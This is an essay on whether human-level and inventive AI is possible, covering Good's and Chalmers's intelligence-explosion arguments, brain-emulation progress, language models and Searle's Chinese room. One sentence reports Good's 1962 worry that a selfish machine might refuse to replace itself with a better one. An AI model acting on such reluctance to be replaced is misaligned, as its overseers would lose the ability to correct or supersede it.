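# Is strong AI possible, and can creativity be formalised in software? The premises of the intelligence-explosion argument

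## What does an intelligence explosion require of machines?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Many writers call it "the singularity", though others use that word more loosely for any technological change too fast to foresee. Superintelligence, the supposed result, is intelligence far above that of the most intelligent human. The idea of an intelligence explosion is nearly as old as the electronic computer, and philosophers still disagree about it. David Thorstad (2024), a critic, calls its claims ambitious and says it has always had defenders.

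The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines being able both to reach human-level intelligence and to invent. They must be able to invent because designing a better machine is creative work, and if the machine is a computer, a program has to do that work. A person can accept one of these premises and reject the other. For example, someone might accept that a computer will one day match an ordinary office worker at everything in the job description, but doubt that it will ever invent anything.

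### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
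2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed this machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. It can improve on that best, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
5. The new machine can do the same in its turn, and so can the one after it, until human intelligence is far behind.

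Good argued directly from better designs to the explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010) by adding the fourth step.

Step 2 makes invention part of what Good means by ultraintelligence. A machine that calculated, translated and passed examinations better than anyone alive, but never arrived at a design its makers could not have reached without it, would not meet Good's definition and would not set off an intelligence explosion.

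Good had been working towards the argument for some years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on early neural networks, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design.

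In the same essay, Good wrote that programs had so far not produced much that was really original. He also considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling. Machines below it would retrieve information, translate languages and even write music and poetry at great speed, but gifted people would find most of the work uninspired. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of an explosive development in the sciences and arts would lie with specially bred men and women. Good therefore saw that capable but unoriginal machines would leave the inventing to people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but gave little argument for this.

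Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive earlier than it has. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in the 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that one would arrive within the twentieth century. These errors count against his sense of timing but do not affect the steps of the argument.

### Algorithms, programs and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that can be carried out without judgement. For example, a person can add one to a number in binary, the notation that uses only the digits 0 and 1, without knowing that the marks stand for numbers. They start at the rightmost digit. If it is a 1, they change it to a 0, move one place to the left and look again. If it is a 0 or an empty space, they write a 1 there and stop. Starting from 1011 (eleven), this turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, giving 1100 (twelve).

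In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine for carrying out such lists. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that fixes what to write, which way to move and which rule to apply next. The adding example is a small Turing machine. Mathematicians call anything such a machine can calculate computable. Turing also showed that a single machine can imitate all the others if their tables are written on its tape. Modern computers run programs in roughly this way, and a program is an algorithm in a form that a general-purpose machine can run. Programs that learn from data are algorithms too, because the instructions for adjusting them are exact, even when nobody could have written down beforehand the rule they end up following.

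### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers recast Good's argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He began with three levels. "AI", in his usage, means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises then run:

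1. *Equivalence.* There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. *Extension.* Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. *Amplification.* Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

If all three premises hold, superintelligence arrives before too long, again absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

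Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban and lack of interest. Good worried about one such case in 1962, that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. The definition covers only obstacles to *using* a capacity. If machines lack the capacity to design better machines, that is not a defeater, and one of the argument's premises is false. If anything that stops an explosion counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be trivially true, because it would mean only that an explosion will happen unless something stops it.

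Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that engineers could in principle emulate a brain and that blind evolution has already produced human intelligence. His case for the extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are extendible, meaning that people can easily improve them to produce more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible. Ordinary human reproduction is not, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation may not be either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects that researchers who built the first AI by a non-extendible method could use it to find an extendible one.

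The case for amplification restates Good's reasoning as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every machine in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++. The argument depends heavily on that condition. Chalmers calls the assumption behind it the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

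By Chalmers's definition, a machine that thinks the same thoughts twice as fast is no more intelligent. He treats a "speed explosion", in which ever-faster machines design ever-faster processors, as a separate idea that could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. High speed would shorten the time between generations, but each generation would still need a better design.

One of the two presuppositions, that machines can reach human level, is the equivalence premise. The other, that machines can invent, is fully required by the amplification premise, where AI₁ has to design AI₂ and people no longer can. The extension premise does not require it, because human engineers can do the extending, with or without the machine's help. The equivalence premise may also require it, depending on whether "human level" includes the ability to invent. If it does, someone who thinks programs cannot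 invent should already reject the equivalence premise; otherwise, the same person can accept a great deal of progress in AI and object only to the amplification premise.

Chalmers's premises are also about machines in general, and he points out that the argument doesn't require an AI to be a computational system. If brains use some physical process that no program can reproduce, engineers might still build a device that uses it. The claim that software can do the inventing is therefore stronger than the argument needs, but it is the claim that matters for AI as people build it.

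### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The phrase "strong AI" has two meanings that are often confused. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used it for the thesis that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind. Other writers use "strong AI" to mean a machine that does at least as well as people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, which is more plainly called "human-level AI".

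A machine could outperform every scientist alive without, in Searle's terms, understanding anything. It would be strong AI in the capability sense but would not prove strong AI in Searle's sense. Searle's target was also narrower than his reputation suggests. He held that brains are machines and that they think, but denied that running a program, any program a Turing machine could run, is by itself enough for thinking.

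An intelligence explosion requires machines to be intelligent only in the capability sense, and Chalmers stipulates this sense for his argument. He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, understood as the physical outputs that a system produces, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent. His conclusion therefore does not establish whether the resulting machines would have minds, though he argues separately that a system which duplicated our internal computational structure would have one. This limitation seems minor for Good's chain of designers, because a successor machine works as well as its design allows, whatever its designer experienced, if anything, while producing it.

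### The argument with one capacity in place of intelligence

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that people and machines could be placed on the same scale. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires only some capacity, *G*, that amplifies itself. The more *G* a system has, the more *G* it can build into other systems, at least in proportion. His example is programming ability. If people write a program that programs better than they do, it could then write an even better one.

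The formal version introduces a second quantity, *G′*, for the highest level of *G* that a system can create. *G* is self-amplifying if two conditions hold. First, our *G′* must exceed our *G*, so that we can build something better at programming than ourselves. Second, among the successors, whenever one system has more *G* than another, its *G′* must be greater by at least the same ratio. If human programmers have an invented score of 100 and the best program they can write scores 110, the ratio is 1.1. That program can then write one that scores at least 121. At that minimum rate, the next scores about 133, and a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. The conditions need to hold only until systems are far past the human level, so physical limits much further up would not change the result.

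Programming ability alone might be of little interest outside the software business. Chalmers therefore adds a second capacity that people care about, *H*, such as scientific reasoning, and assumes that a large enough rise in *G* always brings some rise in *H*. He regards the strength of such correlations as an open question. Programming ability could rise sharply while the ability to solve scientific or social problems stayed roughly the same.

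Under the restatement, machines must be good at designing their own successors, but they need not match people at everything before the process starts. Chalmers allows that the process could in principle begin with a system well below human level overall, provided it could improve itself or design something better, though he adds that humans are the clearest case of a system with this capacity. Every version of the argument still requires machines that can invent.

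### Who denies what

Chalmers sorts the best-known opponents by the step they reject. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Dualists who think that nonphysical processes help control the brain can reach a similar view for a different reason. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1994) argued that no computational machine could ever emulate human thought, though the brain could still be some other kind of mechanism. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block held that even a successful emulation of the brain need not have a mind.

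None of them appears on that list for arguing that invention in particular is beyond a program. The closest is the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who contributed to a symposium on Chalmers's 2010 paper. As Chalmers recounts in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Bringsjord argued that systems limited to what a Turing machine can compute can never create systems that go beyond that limit, so ordinary AI could never produce AI++. His objection concerns which machines can create which others and does not depend on originality. It was also unusual in addressing Chalmers's argument directly. By Chalmers's count, about seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with his arguments in detail.

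| What the critic denies | Who denies it | Where the denial meets the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is a machine | Lucas; some dualists | Equivalence premise |
| A computer can emulate the brain | Dreyfus; Penrose | Equivalence premise, if the AI is to be a program |
| An emulation would have a mind | Searle; Block | Strong AI in Searle's sense; Chalmers's behavioural measure sets the issue aside |
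| Invention can be programmed | Bringsjord comes nearest | Amplification premise, and Good's step 2 |

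## Could a computer do what a brain does?

The claim that a computer could do what a brain does can mean three things. The strongest is that the mind is itself a computation, which the brain carries out much as a laptop runs a program. A more cautious version is that a computer could simulate the brain, as it simulates the weather, whatever thinking turns out to be. The most cautious is that some program could match human performance on intellectual tasks, whether or not it works like a brain.

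Each of these claims is weaker than the one before it. If thinking is a computation, a computer can carry it out too, and so can simulate whatever in the brain matters for thinking. If a simulated brain behaves like the original, it performs as well as the original. Neither inference holds in reverse. A computer can simulate a storm although a storm is not a computation, and a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without working the way a person does.

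An intelligence explosion requires only that a computer match the brain's performance. In Good's chain of designers, each machine has to produce a better design than its predecessor could, and a good design works regardless of how the machine arrived at it.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: which outputs it gives for which inputs, the algorithm that gets it from one to the other, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses these levels to classify objections to conscious machines, but they apply just as well to performance. The paper's example is sorting a list. Bubble sort keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them, but both produce the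 same sorted list. To match human performance, a machine has to do as well as people at the level of inputs and outputs, but it may differ from them at the other two.

In one sense such a program exists, because everything a person will ever type in reply to other people is finite, and a programmer can in principle turn any finite table of inputs and outputs into a program. Ned Block described a machine that converses this way in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). But a table covering every typed conversation of 5,000 characters, using a set of 30 characters, would need a number of entries more than 7,000 digits long, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. The argument therefore depends on whether some program is small and fast enough to run, and whether anyone can find it. The brain is relevant because it is a physical object of modest size that can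 already hold such conversations.

### Why people came to think that the mind is a computation

The computational theory of mind is the view that thinking is a kind of computation that the brain carries out. Each of its best-known versions arose from problems with an earlier view.

In the 1950s some philosophers held that a mental state such as pain is a particular state of the brain. Hilary Putnam objected in *Psychological Predicates* (1967) that this ties pain to one kind of nervous system. An octopus has a very different nervous system but can presumably still feel pain. Putnam proposed that the octopus and the person share a form of organisation.

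A coin-operated turnstile illustrates Putnam's idea. When it is locked, a push does nothing and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. Those facts are all there is to being "locked", and an engineer can build something that satisfies them from steel bars or software. For Putnam, a state counts as pain because of what causes it and what behaviour and other mental states it leads to. A table of rules like a Turing machine's, with probabilities added, could describe all these relations. This view is called machine functionalism, and if it is true, a system made of silicon could have the same mental states as one made of neurons.

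Putnam's machine, however, is in exactly one state at a time. A person believes and wants thousands of things at once and can always think something new. A table with a separate state for every combination would not explain why people who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. For example, anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog.

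Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that the brain computes with something like sentences, in an inner code with a vocabulary and a grammar. The grammar lets a limited stock of symbols produce unlimited thoughts, and putting the same symbols in a different order can produce a different thought. The theory also suggested how a physical system could reason. For example, a machine can follow the rule "from any string of the form *P and Q*, write down *P*" by responding only to the shapes of the symbols, and the rule never leads from a true sentence to a false one.

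Connectionists started from the brain's hardware. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and people recognise a face in well under a second. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982) that the brain therefore has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence, while AI programs of the day took millions. To recognise a face that quickly, the brain must do a great deal in parallel.

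David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues developed the alternative in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Their models consist of many simple units that each add up signals from other units and pass on a signal of their own. The network learns from examples and stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts after each mistake. Damage tends to degrade such networks gradually, as it often does brains.

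Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that nothing about a network guarantees that if it can represent the dog chasing the cat, it can also represent the cat chasing the dog. They argued that a network built to guarantee this would just be one way of constructing a symbol system. The dispute was serious in psychology, but it matters little for an intelligence explosion, because an ordinary computer can run either kind of system. Dreyfus's objection to AI matters little for much the same reason. He denied that the brain works by following rules for symbols but, as Chalmers notes, allowed that it might be a connectionist mechanism.

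If any of these theories is right, the brain is running a program small enough to fit inside a skull, so a computer would not need the impossibly large table or a universe's worth of storage to hold it. The computer might still need far more energy or time to run the program than the brain does.

The computational theory of mind has serious critics. Putnam himself abandoned it, and he and Searle both came to argue that whether a physical object is running a given program depends on how an observer interprets it. Chalmers and others answer that the object's causal structure determines which programs it runs. If Putnam and Searle are right, it is doubtful that the mind is a computation, but a machine that designs better machines would still design them.

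### What the Church–Turing thesis does and does not say

Even if a Turing machine can compute anything computable, it does not follow that it can do whatever the brain does, although people sometimes draw that conclusion.

The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person with unlimited time and paper can calculate by following a mechanical procedure, without using insight. Alonzo Church and Turing each offered an exact definition of calculability in 1936, in very different terms, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. Later definitions also agreed with them. This agreement is good evidence for the thesis, but nobody can strictly prove it, because "what a person can calculate by following a procedure" is an informal idea.

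According to the much bolder physical Church–Turing thesis, a computer can simulate every physical process, including those in which nobody is following a procedure. The physicist David Deutsch gave an exact version in *Quantum Theory, the Church–Turing Principle and the Universal Quantum Computer* (1985). His principle is that a universal computing machine that works by finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system that could exist with finite resources.

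Deutsch noticed that Turing's machine fails this test if the world obeys classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, and a machine that writes one symbol at a time cannot represent them all exactly. He therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it satisfies the principle in a quantum world. His machine can calculate only functions that a Turing machine can also calculate, but it can do some things much faster.

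A hypothetical crystal shows why the original Church–Turing thesis does not entail the physical one. If all possible computer programs were numbered, the crystal would glow in the *n*th second exactly when program *n* would eventually stop if someone ran it. Mathematicians have proved that no Turing machine can work out, for every program, whether it will stop. The crystal would therefore refute the physical thesis, but not the original one, because a person watching a crystal is not calculating by following a procedure. There is no evidence that such crystals exist. Whether they could is a question for physics, and Penrose thinks that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can reproduce.

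If the physical thesis is true and the brain is wholly physical, a computer can simulate the brain. It does not follow that the mind is a computation, any more than it follows that digestion is one. The simulation also might not finish this century, because the thesis sets no limit on running time. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that machines will never reach human-level intelligence, reject Deutsch's principle outright.

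AI would be possible even if something much weaker than the principle were true. Suppose the brain amplifies tiny disturbances, so that any small error in a simulation soon makes it diverge from the original. The simulation would fail to predict what a particular engineer will say next Tuesday, but it could still produce the kind of thing she might have said, and do her job. A real brain is noisy too, and presumably wouldn't do exactly the same thing twice if someone could return it to an earlier state.

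### The emulation argument

Chalmers uses brain emulation to support his equivalence premise, the claim that human-level AI will exist before long. By emulation he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour approximately. The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
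3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. A dualist who thinks that a nonphysical mind steers the brain will disagree. This objection requires nonphysical processes that change what people do and that no engineer could emulate or create. If consciousness is nonphysical but merely accompanies what the brain does, an emulation without consciousness would behave the same way.

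Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, answers that there is little evidence for processes of this kind. Even if consciousness helps to produce behaviour, he sees little reason to think its contribution could not be emulated. He adds that the matter is not entirely settled. That seems fair, because his reply rests on a lack of evidence for the other side, and neuroscientists are a long way from tracing any complicated human decision from start to finish.

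For the second premise, Chalmers relies on an approximate version of the physical thesis. If a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, it can simulate a machine made of them. He also points to scientific progress, which keeps improving our understanding of biological machines and our ability to simulate them. Apart from Penrose's doubts about the physics, the main objection is practical. Simulating every particle in a brain is out of reach, so an emulation has to leave out most of the detail, and nobody yet knows which details it can omit.

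The third premise is close to true by definition, given that Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

The argument also supports the claim that software can invent, since an emulation of an inventive engineer would produce inventions. Anyone who accepts the first two premises but thinks no program can invent has to explain what the engineer had that the emulation lacks, and why the lack would never show up in the emulation's other behaviour.

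### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's other argument does not depend on copying anything:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.

Evolution has no foresight. Engineers do, so they should be able to reach the same result much faster.

The obvious objection is that evolution produced intelligence by luck, or through an enormously complicated history that nobody could repeat. Chalmers responds by rewording both premises to refer to evolution producing intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept, and anyone who believes in extraordinary luck now has to deny the first.

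This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, and the appeal to luck is stronger than it looks. Creatures who wonder how intelligence arose will always find that it arose on their own planet, even if it arises on only one planet in a trillion. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weak evidence of how hard it was to produce. Crows and octopuses provide some independent evidence, because their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago and both can solve fairly complicated problems. This suggests that much of the evolution of intelligence was not a fluke, but as far as anyone knows, it has reached the human level only once.

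If evolution was unlikely to produce intelligence, that would mainly be a problem for someone trying to create AI by rerunning evolution. It would not make intelligence impossible, and engineers today can study a working example, the human brain, which evolution produced without a model to copy. The argument from evolution is therefore better evidence that human-level AI is possible than that it will arrive soon.

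### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. An emulation must produce the same outputs as the brain by reproducing its internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation need only produce the same outputs. In the report, a model counts as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

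Researchers first record the activity of a living animal's brain. They then preserve the brain, slice it and image the slices to trace a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, they build a computer model from the recordings and the connectome, and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Complete; about ten maps of different individuals | Crawling; zigzag movement towards a chemical |
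| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; corrections unfinished in 2025 | Holding position in a current; some eye-movement signals |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 in the male brain and nerve cord | Complete | Feeding and grooming responses; motion vision |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Tests of whether computers can handle the size |

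The human sample is less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their paper.

The fly map is newer. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the map as the largest brain map to date. It covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals from the brain towards the muscles.

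The most impressive test of a wiring map so far used an earlier map of a female fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), modelled more than 127,000 neurons in the simplest workable way. Each neuron adds up its inputs, loses a little of the total over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The map supplies the number of connections between each pair, and a separate prediction of each neuron's chemical type determines whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

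That left a single number to adjust, the strength of one connection. The team set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors at a realistic rate made a neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91% of 164 predictions were correct. The model also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

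Remarkably, this crude model works, which suggests that wiring accounts for most of the behaviour of these circuits and that a model can leave out much of the chemistry. But feeding and grooming are simple, well-studied responses, and the team used the feeding circuit to set the model's one adjustable number. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It has no body and leaves out the direct electrical junctions between neurons and most of the slower chemical signals.

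A fly's brain also may not be a good guide to a mammal's. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and drives much of a fly's behaviour, whereas much of the function of a mammal's cortex comes from learning.

The worm gives more reason for caution. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the animal since 2011. The most complete model, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces one kind of movement. Another group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict neural activity, and the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at best. If errors kept shrinking at the same rate as data was added, accurate predictions about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

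A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to reproduce what the brain does, because it doesn't give the strength or delay of each connection, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. In one study, researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch.

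Recordings of activity could fill many of these gaps, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best efforts reach about half of the worm's neurons and 80% of the zebrafish larva's, usually too slowly to catch individual signals. Wiring and activity data from the same animal are very rare. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect full recordings of mammal brains to be possible in the foreseeable future. They hope to learn in small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then apply the rule to bigger brains.

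Cost is another obstacle, though it is falling. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing all the neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

Several announcements in 2026 made the field sound more advanced than it was. In March a startup, Eon Systems, said that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model came from Shiu's paper and that the company had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. After the male fly map came out in September, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault looked into them and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of those whose code he could find lacked a full loop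 from sensation to movement. The fly in his title could play only the one music track it had trained on, and made little use of what it saw.

It may still be possible to emulate a human brain. The worm's modellers lacked measurements that better instruments could supply, and the fly result is encouraging. But researchers have not finished emulating the worm's 300 neurons, so their progress gives little support for predictions of an emulated human in the next few decades. Chalmers's "before long" allows centuries, which is a much easier deadline to meet.

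### Systems that copy no brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Far more people work on AI systems that are not based on the wiring of any animal's brain. A large language model, for example, is an enormous connectionist network. Engineers train it to predict the next fragment of a text, adjusting its weights slightly after each attempt, and then train it further on particular tasks. The same trained network can translate a letter, explain a contract and write a computer program.

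In 2010 Chalmers listed machine learning as one of four routes to AI, along with emulation, artificial evolution and writing the program by hand, and he doubted only the last. Optimistic predictions about AI had often failed, and he quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God." Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that no one had come close to finding them.

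Language models provide direct evidence on whether a program can match human performance. Block's table was too large to build, but a language model fits in a data centre and can give sensible answers in conversations that nobody has had before. If a language model does an intellectual task well, then a workable program for that task exists, whether or not the mind is a computation and whatever physics the brain relies on. Machine learning is also probably what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent systems, while emulation may not be extendible.

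The evidence comes one task at a time, however, and may not generalise. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A general-purpose model learns from many people's writing, but it too may do well on the kinds of problem people have written about and badly on others.

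The diary example is an objection to the idea that such a model could *be* its author, but an intelligence explosion does not require that. A machine can design a better chip without having anyone's childhood memories. Training can also go beyond imitation, for example by rewarding a system when its solutions to problems pass a test. But if the suspicion is right, it should show in invention, because an inventor has to deal with something nobody has written about yet.

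Some AI researchers, including Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, argue that current systems lack something essential to general intelligence. Campero and colleagues observe that this could mean either that every digital approach will run into similar limits or that a different program would succeed, such as one that combines neural networks with explicit symbols. LeCun and Marcus have mostly argued for different programs. On that reading, they agree that some software could reach human level but disagree about which software will.

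An emulated brain, if anyone could build one, would have every human ability, including the ability to invent. A language model may not, so its makers have to test it to find out what it can do. Passing examinations or writing routine programs does not show that it can invent.

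## Does the Chinese room show that machines cannot be intelligent?

In the Chinese room, a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to understand anything. If he was right, strong AI in his sense and the computational theory of mind are both false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* says the argument counts especially against the computational theory. The argument does not settle whether machines can do intelligent things, although people often cite it as if it did.

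### The man and the rules

Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most readers will say no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Believers in strong AI, in Searle's sense, claimed that the program literally understood the story.

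Searle imagines he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He isn't confident he could tell Chinese from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles. People outside send in a second batch of Chinese, with rules in English for matching it to the first. Then they send a third batch, with more rules that tell him what symbols to send back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he sends back "answers" and the rules in English "the program".

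After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well without the rules. But he knows what the English stories are about, and he has no idea that the Chinese one has a hamburger in it. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. Searle argues that if he doesn't understand Chinese by running it, neither does a computer.

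The story doesn't depend on the room making mistakes. Searle wrote that a system could have human abilities in some field without any *intentionality*, philosophers' word for the way a belief or desire is about something. His example was his desk adding machine, which calculates but doesn't know that "4" means four.

### The argument in premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out in a form that is easier to check:

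1. Computer programs are syntactic. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape and arrangement.
2. Human minds have semantic content. Their thoughts mean something.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs are neither the same thing as minds nor sufficient for them.

The Chinese room supports premise 3. The man has all the syntax anyone could ask for and still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

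Searle said he had not proved that computers can't think, because the brain thinks and can be described as a computer, or that only living things can think. He added the premise that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. Similarly, he said, an electric engine needs at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. He considered it an open question whether people could build something that causes a mind out of silicon.

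Some of Searle's critics told him that engineers would one day build machines with whatever causal powers understanding requires. He replied that he had no objection, but that this changed the subject, because his argument was only about programs.

The conclusion is therefore weaker than it sounds, even as a claim about minds. A computer running a program is also a physical object, and the premises leave open what its physical processes might produce. Searle thought it scientifically out of the question that his computer gave off consciousness the way it gave off heat, but he admitted that the Chinese room doesn't refute the idea.

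If the argument works at all, it also covers neural networks. Searle imagined a "Chinese gym" full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one or more units in a network, and pointed out that none of them would learn Chinese. One man could do all the work alone, since an ordinary computer can carry out any parallel computation one step at a time. The same is true of a large language model, although its "rules" are instructions for doing arithmetic with its weights, not a rule book about restaurants.

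A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each fragment of a word. If the man in the Chinese room did these by hand, one per second without sleeping, each fragment would take him more than 6,000 years. Searle insisted that speed makes no difference to whether something understands. He may be right, but it is hard to trust anyone's intuition about what would be going on in such a room.

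### The systems reply

The most popular objection is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. He is only one part of that system, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, just as a single neuron that doesn't understand Chinese is only one part of a Chinese speaker's brain.

Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head, so that he can even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Since the system is just a part of him, Searle says, it can't understand Chinese either.

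This requires the principle that if a man doesn't understand something, nothing in him does, and it is not clear why anyone should accept that. Suppose somebody asks the man in English whether he is married, and he truthfully says no. When they ask him in Chinese, he follows the rules and writes symbols that, unknown to him, mean "yes, for thirty years", because the programmers gave their Chinese speaker a life story. The two answers come from separate stores of information, with no access from one to the other. If there is any understanding of Chinese here, asking the man about it in English would not reveal it. Similarly, when one computer imitates another, a fault or a file in the imitated machine needn't belong to the machine imitating it.

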